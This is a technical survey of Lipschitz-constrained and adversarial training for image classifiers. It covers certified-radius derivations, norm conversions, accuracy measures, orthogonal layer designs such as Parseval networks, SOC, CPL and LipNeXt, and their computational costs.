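# Lipschitz-constrained training and adversarial training: effects on input sensitivity, accuracy costs and methods of measurement

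## What input sensitivity is and how it limits robustness

The input sensitivity of a neural network is how much its output changes when its input changes a little. Most research on it concerns image classifiers. Such a network takes an image as a list of numbers, computes a score for each possible class, and predicts the class with the highest score. A small, deliberately chosen change to the image can often give a different class the highest score. Two families of training methods reduce this sensitivity. Lipschitz-constrained training builds a provable limit on sensitivity into the network, and adversarial training trains the network on inputs altered to cause errors.

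*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on Lipschitz-constrained training, gives an example using an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. A ResNet-56, a common type of image network, scores the correct class 10.2 points above its nearest rival. Moving the image towards the boundary with another class eliminates that lead within a distance of about 0.07. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a distance of 0.07 spread evenly over the image changes each number by about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files. An image just past that point is an adversarial example, an input changed within a small allowance so that the network gets it wrong. The example raises a question that can be stated exactly: how far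 can the output move for a given move of the input?

Two early papers independently showed this weakness. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first presented in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to disguise malicious PDF files from detectors, keeping each altered file within a maximum distance of the original. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the same weakness in deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example". Their altered photographs looked unchanged to people, but the network AlexNet labelled them all as ostriches.

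Random changes do far less harm than adversarial ones. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The digits were hardly readable, yet the network classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero. Input sensitivity in this field therefore means the worst case over all directions of change, and an average over random noise is a poor measure of it.

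### Norms, budgets and slopes

A norm measures the size of a change in the input, δ, which is a list of d numbers. The l2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), and the l-infinity norm is its largest entry, ignoring sign. The perturbation budget ε (epsilon) is the largest change considered in a given norm, and the inputs within that budget form a "ball" around the original. An l-infinity ball is a cube, because every pixel can change by up to ε at the same time. In an l2 ball, the squared changes can sum to at most ε², so one pixel can change a lot if the others barely change.

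Neither norm measures how different two images look to a person. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies the l-infinity norm on the grounds that a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than the image format can store. In the paper's example, changing each pixel value by 0.007, about one step of an 8-bit image, altered the prediction of the network GoogLeNet.

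For the output, let F(x) be the list of scores that the network computes for input x. The Jacobian J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of every score with respect to every input number at x. For very small changes,

F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + J(x)δ.

The spectral norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The spectral norm of the Jacobian at x is therefore the steepest slope of the scores at x, but the slope may be much steeper a short distance away.

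A Lipschitz constant covers the whole distance. It is the smallest L such that

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖₂ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖₂

for every pair of inputs x and x′. If the pairs range over all possible inputs, the constant is global. If they range only over a stated neighbourhood, such as the ball around one image, it is local. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review of the subject, set out the link between the two ideas: over a region without gaps or dents, the Lipschitz constant equals the largest slope anywhere in it. The slope at one image can thus never exceed the local constant around that image, and the local constant can never exceed the global one.

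### The margin certificate

A Lipschitz constant limits how far the scores can move for a given change in the input. Whether the prediction changes also depends on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) comb​ines the two into a robustness guarantee with a short derivation.

Suppose the network classifies x correctly as class c, and let j be any other class. A change δ moves the score of c by some amount a and the score of j by some amount b, so the lead of c over j changes by a − b. The two scores are only part of the output, so the Lipschitz condition gives

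√(a² + b²) ≤ L ‖δ‖₂.

For any two numbers, (a − b)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), because the difference between the two sides is (a + b)², which is never negative. Taking square roots,

|a − b| ≤ √2 · L ‖δ‖₂.

The lead of c over j therefore stays positive as long as √2 · L ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than the lead. The margin is the smallest of these leads, so no change can alter the prediction if

‖δ‖₂ < margin / (√2 · L).

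The right-hand side is the certified radius. For example, if a network with L = 1 scores the correct class 2.0 and the runner-up 1.5, the margin is 0.5 and the radius is 0.5 / 1.414, or about 0.35. In the worst case, the top score falls by 0.25 and the runner-up rises by 0.25, so they meet at 1.75. The score vector has then moved √(0.25² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.35, the most that L = 1 allows for an input change of that length.

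This radius is the largest that can be certified from the margin and L alone. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows this by constructing a function with the given constant whose top two scores tie exactly at the certified distance. More information can give a larger radius. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a check that uses a separate Lipschitz constant for the lead over each rival class. Such a constant is at most √2 · L and may be well below it, for instance when two scores tend to rise and fall together. A local constant can also help, because it excludes steep slopes far from the image. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021) proves the same certificate in local form, provided the constant holds over the whole ball being certified. A constant valid only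 within 0.2 of an image therefore cannot certify a radius of 0.3, however wide the margin.

For other norms, only the factor in front of L changes. Luo and colleagues derive a factor of 2^(1 − 1/p) for the lp norm, which is √2 for l2 and 2 for l-infinity. L must be defined with respect to the same norm as the perturbation budget.

The certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, whether or not it is correct. If a network misclassifies an image by a wide margin, the same calculation, with the predicted class in place of the correct one, proves that the network also misclassifies every nearby image. Accuracy figures for certified networks therefore count an image only if its prediction is both certified and correct.

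### Why a small Lipschitz constant proves nothing by itself

Multiplying every score in the worked example by 10 changes the scores to 20 and 15, the margin to 5 and L to 10. The highest score still belongs to the same class for every input, and the certified radius is 5 / (10 × 1.414), again about 0.35. Dividing the original scores by 1,000 would reduce the Lipschitz constant to 0.001 without making the network more robust.

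Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) state the argument in general form in *Pay attention to your loss*. Any standard feed-forward network has a finite Lipschitz constant, and dividing its scores by that constant produces a 1-Lipschitz network (one whose constant is at most 1) with the same decision boundary, accuracy and robustness to attack. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, had already used this point to object to earlier work that treated the constant alone as the control on vulnerability. The objection is sound because the ratio of margin to slope limits robustness, so reporting one without the other is uninformative.

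The CIFAR-10 example shows how misleading either number can be on its own. The ResNet-56's margin fell from 10.2 to zero over a distance of 0.07, an average slope of about 146. By the inequality above, the Lipschitz constant of its scores must be at least 146 / √2, or roughly 100. Brau and colleagues compare it with a 1-Lipschitz network that has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. The second network's margin is thirty times smaller, but its prediction is guaranteed not to change over more than three times the distance.

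Rescaling a network by its Lipschitz constant L gives a robustness certificate that can be read from the margins, but L is hard to compute. Béthune and colleagues note that computing it exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known, and that multiplying upper bounds for the separate layers is an easier alternative. Szegedy and colleagues computed such bounds for the eight main layers of AlexNet. They range from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. Dividing by a number that large gives a certificate that is correct but almost always useless. Szegedy and colleagues add that large upper bounds do not imply that adversarial examples exist, while small ones rule them out. The rescaling argument qualifies the second claim, because whether a bound is small enough depends on the size of the margin.

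### Converting between norms

Researchers usually test adversarial training with l-infinity budgets and Lipschitz-constrained networks with l2 budgets, so their figures need conversion before anyone compares them. For an input of d numbers,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √d · ‖δ‖∞.

The right-hand limit is reached when every entry changes by the same amount, as at a corner of the l-infinity cube. CIFAR-10 images have 3072 entries, and √3072 is about 55.4. The usual l-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 steps out of 255. The corners of that cube are at an l2 distance of 55.4 × 8/255, or about 1.74, from the original image. The usual certified l2 radius is 36/255, or about 0.14, which is roughly a twelfth of that distance.

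Neither ball contains the other. The l2 ball includes an image in which one colour value has moved by 36 steps, which exceeds the l-infinity budget. But a proof of stability within an l2 distance of 36/255 covers a uniform change of only about 0.65 of a step per colour value, which is less than the l-infinity budget allows. A score of 60% therefore means something different under each budget, and the l-infinity test includes images much further from the original.

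The choice of norm can reverse the ranking of two methods. Tsuzuku and colleagues certified a median l2 radius of 1.02 on handwritten digits of 784 pixels, which guarantees an l-infinity radius of 1.02/√784 = 0.036. With the same network design, a method by Kolter and Wong had certified a larger l-infinity radius, 0.1, for more than 94% of examples. But that guarantees an l2 radius of only 0.1, about a tenth of what Tsuzuku and colleagues obtained.

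Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why tiny changes to many pixels add up. The model's score is the sum of n inputs, each multiplied by its weight. If m is the average absolute weight, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by εmn. The effect grows in proportion to n, while the l-infinity size of the change remains ε. With 3,072 inputs and a budget of 8/255, the score moves by about 96m. Goodfellow and colleagues also showed that a model does not have to be deep to be this sensitive. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and an l-infinity change of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%.

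### Three kinds of accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and would still classify correctly under every change within the budget. Researchers want to know true robust accuracy but can rarely compute it. Brau and colleagues point out that deciding exactly whether a change within the budget can alter the classification of a single input is already NP-complete for common networks. Researchers therefore use two measurable quantities in place of true robust accuracy.

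Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a given set of attacks. An attack is a search for a damaging change. If it succeeds, the input is certainly not robust; if it fails, a damaging change may still exist that the search missed. Empirical robust accuracy is therefore an upper estimate of true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack can only bring it down. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof, such as the margin certificate, establishes stability within the budget. Every input in that group is truly robust, but some robust inputs may lie outside it because the proof was too weak to cover them. For one network, one set of test inputs, one norm and one budget,

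certified robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

Suppose a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, attacks succeed on 300 of those, and certificates prove that 450 of the rest are robust. Its clean accuracy is 90%, and its true robust accuracy is between 45% and 60%. Better attacks can lower the 60% bound, and better proofs can raise the 45% bound.

The certified radius can be far smaller than the change an attack needs. For an ordinary network on handwritten digits, Tsuzuku and colleagues could certify a median l2 radius of only 0.012, while the attack they used needed changes with a median size of 0.97. The typical distance to the nearest adversarial example lay somewhere between these two values, which differ by a factor of about eighty.

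Empirical robustness figures also depend heavily on the attack budget. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, Tsuzuku and colleagues measured 98.3% clean accuracy for a conventionally trained network. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 72.4% at an l2 budget of 0.2, 21.0% at 0.5 and 2.0% at 1.0. A network they trained for wide certified margins kept 86.9%, 55.1% and 17.7% at the same budgets, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 96.4%. The attack ran for 100 steps from a single starting point, so a stronger one might have further reduced both networks' accuracy at every budget.

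### The two training methods

Lipschitz-constrained training limits the sensitivity of a network by limiting that of each layer. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the network's constant, so designers construct or adjust each layer to have a constant of at most 1, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz. A certified radius can then be computed by running the network once and dividing the margin between the top two scores by √2. Brau and colleagues warn that if training ignores margins, a 1-Lipschitz network may produce correct certificates with radii close to zero. Training must therefore also push the correct score well above the others, and it cannot do this by simply scaling up all the scores, as it could in an ordinary network.

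Adversarial training changes the training examples without changing the network's architecture. At each step, an attack searches the ball around a training image for a change that raises the loss, the number that training tries to reduce. The network then learns from the altered image with its original label. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and projects the result back into the ball after each one. Using an early version with a one-step attack, Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate on adversarial handwritten digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. The search may miss the worst change in the ball, so the loss that training reduces may be lower than the worst-case loss. Adversarial training can make a network much harder to fool, but it doesn't certify robustness, which has to be tested with attacks on the finished network or proved separately.

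## How Lipschitz bounds are built into network layers

A network applies its layers one after another, so the product of their Lipschitz constants is an upper bound on the network's constant, and a stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is 1-Lipschitz at any depth. A typical layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant vector, and applies an activation function. Adding a constant does not affect the difference between two outputs, so the Lipschitz constant of the linear part is the spectral norm of W. The most common activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and keeps the rest, which makes it 1-Lipschitz. A network of these layers is therefore 1-Lipschitz if the spectral norm of every weight matrix is kept at or below 1.

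The product of the layers' spectral norms can exceed the network's true Lipschitz constant. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they return every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The bound is exact for a product of orthogonal matrices, because they preserve the length of every vector. The singular values of a matrix are its stretch factors along a set of perpendicular directions, and in an orthogonal matrix they all equal 1.

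Orthogonal matrices also prevent the network from being too insensitive to its input. A matrix with a spectral norm of 1 can have other singular values far below 1. If 20 layers each multiply some feature of the image by 0.9, only about 12% of it reaches the scores, which is too little to help separate the classes by a wide margin. Most designers therefore aim for orthogonal or nearly orthogonal matrices. They can impose the constraint through the training loss, the formula that computes the weights, or the rule that updates them.

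### A penalty in the training loss

A square matrix W is orthogonal when WᵀW equals the identity matrix I. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, turned this condition into a penalty for each layer,

R(W) = (β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²,

where the bars stand for the square root of the summed squares of the entries, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Driving R to zero after every training update would be slow, so Cisse and colleagues took a single corrective step each time:

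W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This step leaves the singular vectors unchanged and replaces each singular value s with (1 + β)s − βs³. Brau and colleagues point out that with β = 1/2, the step is one round of an orthogonalization algorithm that Björck and Bowie published in 1971. Each round then replaces s with 1.5s − 0.5s³, so four rounds take a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. Convergence is fast near 1 because each round reduces a small distance e from 1 to about 1.5e².

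Parseval networks use a far weaker correction. For their convolutional networks, Cisse and colleagues chose β = 0.0003 on the CIFAR datasets and 0.0001 on SVHN. At β = 0.0003, one step moves a singular value of 0.5 to only 0.5001. When a singular value is close to 1, each step removes 0.06% of its remaining distance from 1. Halving that distance takes about 1,150 steps, or three passes through the CIFAR-10 training images in batches of 128, and every ordinary update can push the weights away from orthogonality again. In fully connected networks, Cisse and colleagues saved further time by correcting a random 30% of each matrix's rows at each step.

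The singular values that Cisse and colleagues measured after training clustered tightly around 1, whereas ordinary training left them widely spread. But a certificate requires values of at most 1, and small excesses compound with depth. If each of 28 layers had a constant of 1.05, the bound for the whole network would be 3.9. Cisse and colleagues also used only ordinary weight decay, a mild penalty on large weights, on the final layer. They tested robustness with attacks and issued no certificates.

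Other penalties apply to the network as a whole. In *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) added the square of a certified Lipschitz bound to the training loss. They computed the bound with a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that can account for how layers interact and so gives a smaller constant than multiplying the layers' constants together. The computation needed to solve it grows with the cube of the number of activation functions. For larger networks, ul Abdeen and colleagues split the problem into one condition per layer, which they check on random low-dimensional projections. The exact solution of each layer's condition is the square of its spectral norm, so the faster method goes back to bounding the network by the product of its layers' constants.

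### Weights computed from free parameters

A layer can guarantee the constraint by storing an unrestricted matrix θ and computing its weights as W = Φ(θ), where Φ maps any θ to a matrix that satisfies the constraint. Gradient descent updates θ as usual, but each training step must also evaluate Φ and differentiate through it. After training, the designer can compute W once and store it, so a fully connected layer then runs as fast as an ordinary one.

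Spectral normalization, which Miyato and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the simplest formula: it divides θ by its spectral norm. It estimates the norm by power iteration, which multiplies a vector by θ and θᵀ repeatedly until the vector lines up with the direction that θ stretches most. Stopping too early gives too low an estimate. The division scales all singular values equally, so 4, 2 and 0.4 become 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and the layer meets the constraint but is far from orthogonal. *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) instead uses the Björck algorithm, which also raises the small singular values. Anil and colleagues ran two or three rounds at each training step and at least 15 at the end, to make the finished matrices orthogonal to high accuracy.

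Other formulas start from a skew-symmetric matrix, one that changes sign when its rows and columns swap places (Aᵀ = −A). Any square θ yields one as A = θ − θᵀ. The matrix exponential,

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …,

is then orthogonal, because its transpose is exp(−A), which is also its inverse. The Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, has the same property and replaces the infinite sum with a matrix inversion. In two dimensions, A has rows (0, −a) and (a, 0), with a single free number a. The exponential is a rotation by a radians, and the Cayley transform is a rotation by 2 arctan(a) in the opposite direction. For a = 1 these angles are 57° and 90°. Whatever value training gives to a, the result is a rotation, which stretches nothing.

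Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) avoid both the inversion and the infinite sum. They multiply column i of the free matrix P by

(Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

The entries of PᵀP measure how much pairs of columns overlap. If the columns are perpendicular, the formula scales each to length 1 and the matrix becomes orthogonal. If they overlap, it shrinks them further, by just enough to guarantee a spectral norm of at most 1. Two identical columns of length 1, for example, each shrink by a factor of √2, which gives singular values of 1 and 0. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports that training for certified robustness drives such layers close to orthogonality in practice.

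### Why convolutions are harder

Image networks consist largely of convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, over the image and computes a weighted sum at every position. Each layer has many channels, which are separate grids of numbers for the same image, and a separate kernel links each input channel to each output channel. A convolution is linear, so its Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of a matrix. For a 32 × 32 image with 64 input and 64 output channels, that matrix has 4.3 billion entries, although the 3 × 3 kernels that determine it contain only 36,864 numbers.

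A convolutional layer can amplify its input even when its kernel has length 1, because each pixel contributes to several outputs. For example, the kernel (0.71, 0.71) has length 1. It turns a single pixel of value 1 into two pixels of 0.71, which keeps the signal's length the same, but it multiplies a uniform row of pixels by 1.41. Cisse and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the output by the square root of the kernel's width. The kernel in the example then becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the layer can no longer amplify any input. It leaves a uniform row unchanged but erases a row that alternates between +1 and −1.

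*1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau et al., 2024) reviews seven constructions that bound the convolution itself. Block convolution orthogonal parameterization (BCOP) makes 2k − 1 small matrices orthogonal with the Björck algorithm and combines them into one k × k kernel whose convolution is orthogonal. Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC) applies the exponential series to a convolution, and each further term requires one more pass of the kernel over the image. The original version of SOC uses 5 terms in training and 12 at inference.

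The Cayley and LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) methods work on the image's Fourier transform, which describes it as a sum of waves. If the image wraps around at its edges, a convolution acts on each wave frequency separately, through a small matrix that mixes the channels. The convolution is orthogonal when all these matrices are orthogonal. The 32 × 32 image above has 1,024 frequencies, so the layer has to orthogonalize about a thousand 64 × 64 complex matrices, while a fully connected layer has only one matrix. The resulting kernel is as large as the image, so the network has to run these layers in the frequency domain even after training.

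### Residual layers with the activation inside the bound

Many modern networks use residual connections, which add a layer's input x to its output f(x). Even if f is 1-Lipschitz, the sum can have a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the bound for 20 such layers is 2²⁰, or about a million. Cisse and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average of x and f(x), which is 1-Lipschitz when f is. However, averaging can lose information. For example, if f(x) = −x, equal weights give zero for every input.

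The convex potential layer (CPL) subtracts a carefully scaled term instead. With σ for the activation function and b for a constant vector, it computes

x − (2 / ‖W‖₂²) Wᵀσ(Wx + b).

The bound depends on the activation function as well as the weights. The Jacobian of this layer is I − (2/‖W‖₂²) WᵀSW, where S is a diagonal matrix of the slopes of σ, which are 0 or 1 for ReLU. The matrix WᵀSW is symmetric with eigenvalues between 0 and ‖W‖₂², so the Jacobian is symmetric with eigenvalues between −1 and 1, and its spectral norm is at most 1. This proof works only if σ is non-decreasing with slopes of at most 1 and the same W appears on both sides of σ. A general residual layer has neither property, so its bound is much worse.

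With a single number as input, W = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which is x for negative inputs and −x for positive ones, or −|x|. The slope changes sign at zero but has size 1 on both sides, which ReLU alone cannot achieve.

CPL estimates the spectral norm of W by power iteration. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL) has the same form but replaces the spectral norm with AOL's scaling and learnable weights, so it needs no iterative estimate.

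### Updates that stay on the set of orthogonal matrices

In all these constructions, Φ stays inside the network throughout training. A newer approach stores the orthogonal matrix itself and changes the optimizer so that each update produces another orthogonal matrix. The largest certified networks of this kind, the LipNeXt models that Hu and colleagues published in January 2026, have up to two billion parameters.

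LipNeXt's optimizer starts with the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to an orthogonal weight matrix X. Subtracting a multiple of G from X would generally destroy orthogonality. The product XᵀG splits into a symmetric part, which would stretch the matrix, and a skew-symmetric part, which would rotate it. The optimizer removes the stretching:

projected gradient = G − X · ½(XᵀG + GᵀX).

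Even a step along the projected gradient leaves the set of orthogonal matrices, just as a straight step along a tangent leaves a circle. The optimizer therefore multiplies the orthogonal matrix X by the exponential of a small skew-symmetric matrix A, computed from the projected gradient and the learning rate. Since exp(A) is a rotation, the product is also orthogonal.

Computing a full matrix exponential at every step would be too slow. Hu and colleagues observed that large networks need small learning rates, around 0.001, so A is usually small and the first few terms of the series suffice. Their optimizer measures the size of A by the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the size is below 0.05, the optimizer keeps the terms up to A²/2; below 0.25, up to A³/6; and below 1, up to A⁴/24. For larger updates it computes the full exponential. SOC truncates the same series but needs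 more terms because it applies the series to the whole parameter, which does not shrink with the learning rate.

Cutting off the series after the squared term makes a rotation by a small angle t stretch vectors by a factor of about 1 + t⁴/8. A size below 0.05 limits the angle to 0.035, so one update stretches the matrix by at most two parts in ten million. These errors accumulate over many thousands of updates, so at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) the optimizer computes the singular value decomposition X = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and replaces X with UVᵀ. This sets every singular value back to 1 and gives the orthogonal matrix nearest to X.

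The last component adapts Lookahead, a technique that steadies training by periodically moving the weights back to the midpoint between their current and earlier values. The midpoint of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal. For example, averaging rotations by 0° and 90° gives a matrix that shrinks every vector to 71% of its length. LipNeXt's optimizer instead adds up the recent matrices A, returns to the earlier weights and applies half the total, which in this example is a rotation by 45°. In an ablation on CIFAR-10, removing either Lookahead or the correction at the end of each epoch lowered certified accuracy at radius 36/255 by a little under one percentage point.

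This optimizer handles only square matrices, and Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. To combine information from neighbouring pixels, it shifts a sixteenth of the channels up by one pixel, a sixteenth down, a sixteenth left and a sixteenth right. Values that leave one edge return at the opposite one. The shift only rearranges values, so it preserves their norm exactly, and it has no parameters to constrain.

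Hu and colleagues justify the choice with a theorem that a convolution within a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift. Their proof has a gap because it uses only the facts that the squares of the entries sum to 1 and that the entries themselves sum to 1 or −1, and the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) satisfies both. The result can be proved another way for images at least twice as wide as the kernel. Two images with one non-zero pixel each, in different positions, are perpendicular, so their outputs, which are two copies of the kernel, must be perpendicular too. If the kernel had several non-zero entries, one could place the pixels so that the copies overlap only where the last non-zero entry of one meets the first non-zero entry of the other. The product of those entries is not zero, so the outputs would not be perpendicular.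 The theorem does not apply to layers that mix channels, and BCOP kernels can be orthogonal without being shifts.

A LipNeXt block puts these parts together as follows:

1. It adds a learned number to each pixel position, so that later layers can tell positions apart.
2. It multiplies the channels at each pixel by an orthogonal matrix R, shifts a quarter of the resulting channels, and multiplies by Rᵀ to undo the first mixing.
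3. It multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix M and adds a constant vector.
4. It takes the absolute value of 75% of the channels and leaves the others unchanged.

The shift keeps R and Rᵀ from cancelling. Each block shifts a different learned mixture of channels, and information spreads further across the image with depth. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.0% with the shift, 62.2% without it, and 79.0% when every channel was shifted. Hu and colleagues suspect that shifting every channel makes the network lose positional information.

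### Gradient attenuation and the choice of activation

Activation functions can reduce a network's sensitivity even when its weights are orthogonal. During training, the gradient passes backwards through the layers, and no layer in a 1-Lipschitz network can increase the gradient's norm. ReLU reduces the norm by setting the gradient's entries to zero for all units with negative input. This gradual loss is called gradient attenuation.

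Anil and colleagues proved that a single-output network must be linear if its weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1, its activation function acts on each number separately and never decreases (as with ReLU), and its gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere. With ReLU, the gradient keeps a norm of 1 only if every unit that affects the output is active, and a network whose units are always active is linear.

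The absolute value |x| is the simplest example of a function that a ReLU network cannot represent under this constraint. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. An ordinary ReLU network computes it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to the pair (x, −x), which has length √2·|x|, so the layer's spectral norm is √2. The last layer adds two numbers and also has a spectral norm of √2. Dividing both layers' weights by √2 reduces each norm to 1, which satisfies the constraint, but the output is then |x|/2, with half the permitted slope.

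Anil and colleagues proposed the GroupSort activation function, which splits its inputs into groups and sorts each group. Sorting only reorders numbers, so it preserves the length of the gradient. With groups of two, GroupSort is called MaxMin, and a network that uses it can compute |x| with its full slope of ±1. The first layer produces (x/√2, −x/√2), sorting puts the larger number first to give (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|. LipNeXt's activation is closely related, because rotating a pair of numbers by 45°, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back gives the pair's maximum and minimum.

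The effect also appears on real data. Anil and colleagues trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 10 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The GroupSort network's slopes came close to 10, but the ReLU network's reached only about 8. In the most tightly constrained ReLU networks, about 10% of the units were active for every image, so they added no nonlinearity.

Another of their experiments tested the activation and the weight constraint separately. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks to score real MNIST digits higher on average than computer-generated ones, by as wide a gap as possible. The Wasserstein distance between the two sets is the largest gap any 1-Lipschitz function can achieve, so a wider gap means a more expressive network. With spectral normalization, ReLU networks reached a gap of 0.95 and MaxMin networks 1.36. With Björck orthogonalization, they reached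 1.40 and 2.16. Orthogonal weights and a sorting activation each widened the gap, and using both more than doubled it.

*ExLipBaB* (2026), a paper on computing exact Lipschitz constants, reports training networks on the absolute value function without a Lipschitz constraint, from 20 random starting points. The ReLU networks learned it reasonably well, and most had a true Lipschitz constant very close to 1. However, the product of their layers' constants overestimated the true value by almost 200% on average, compared with 60% for GroupSort networks. The difficulty that constrained ReLU networks have with functions like |x| therefore comes from requiring each layer to have a constant of at most 1, since a ReLU network can meet that limit as a whole even when its layers exceed it.

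Residual connections remove the obstacle for ReLU. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) showed that one CPL layer with ReLU can compute MaxMin exactly, turning a pair (x, y) into its maximum and minimum. With W = (−1, 1)/√2 and no constant vector, the layer adds ReLU(y − x) to x and subtracts it from y, so the two numbers swap places if y is larger and stay the same otherwise.

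The ability to take maxima and minima matters because of a theorem that Anil and colleagues adapted from classical analysis. It says that a family of single-output 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed and bounded set of inputs can approximate every such function as closely as desired if it meets two conditions. First, the maximum and minimum of any two members must also belong to the family. Second, for any two inputs, and any two output values no further apart than the inputs, some member must take those values at those inputs. Anil and colleagues used the theorem to prove that GroupSort networks can approximate all these functions when the weights are constrained by the sum of absolute values in each row. They left open the case more common in practice, where the spectral norm is constrained instead. Their proof doesn't cover that case because it places two networks side by side, and stacking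 two matrices of spectral norm 1 can produce a matrix with a larger norm.

Murari and colleagues proved the corresponding result for residual ReLU networks and distances measured in the l2 norm. Their first theorem requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz but leaves the first layer's weights unconstrained, so it does not cover existing CPL networks, which constrain that layer. A second theorem gives explicit limits for every layer and needs a width of only d + 3 for inputs of d numbers, but it requires additional linear maps between the residual layers. Both theorems concern networks with a single output, whereas a classifier has one score per class. With several outputs, the networks can still approximate any 1-Lipschitz function but need not be 1-Lipschitz themselves. The theorems also do not limit the depth required or show that training would find the right weights.

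### Compute, memory and exactness

Prach and colleagues compared the computation required by seven constructions in networks with the same overall design. The table gives their estimates for a layer with c channels and an image s pixels wide. The computation on the input is repeated for every image, while the computation on the weights happens once per training step and is unnecessary after training if the designer stores the result.

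| Layer | Work on each input | Work on the weights grows with | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 1 convolution | c³ | at most 1 |
| BCOP | 1 convolution | c³ | orthogonal |
| CPL | 2 convolutions | s²c² | at most 1 |
| SLL | 2 convolutions | c³ | at most 1 |
| SOC | 5 convolutions in training | c² | orthogonal |
| Cayley | Fourier transforms | s²c³ | orthogonal |
| LOT | Fourier transforms | s²c³ | orthogonal |

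Running times differed less than the number of convolutions did, because graphics processors do much of the work in parallel. In training, CPL was only slightly slower than an ordinary convolution and SOC was about three times slower. BCOP, Cayley and LOT took much longer. Memory was the tightest limit for LOT, which stores about 4s²c²t numbers per layer for t rounds of its orthogonalization algorithm. With 64 channels, a 32 × 32 image and the usual 10 rounds, a layer whose kernels would normally hold 36,864 numbers needs 168 million. The largest LOT network did not fit on a processor with 80 GB of memory. After weighing computing requirements against certified accuracy, Prach and colleagues recommended CPL for general use, and AOL or BCOP where the speed of the trained network matters most.

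Later work has changed that ranking, because exact orthogonality now takes much less computation than Prach and colleagues found. *Orthogonium*, a software library by Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), includes an orthogonal convolution that extends BCOP. On ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs, it took at most 1.13 times as long as an ordinary convolution. The library's version of SOC computes the exponential once per update and stores it, so the computation this takes no longer grows with the number of images in a batch.

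LipNeXt reduces computing time further. On a machine with eight H100 processors, a LipNeXt model with one billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet. BRONet, a 2025 network that works in the frequency domain, took 10.5 minutes with 86 million parameters. Part of LipNeXt's advantage comes from bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that modern processors handle quickly. BRONet can't use bfloat16 because it computes with complex numbers. LiResNet, an earlier network that relies on power iteration, sometimes overflowed when Hu and colleagues ran it in bfloat16.

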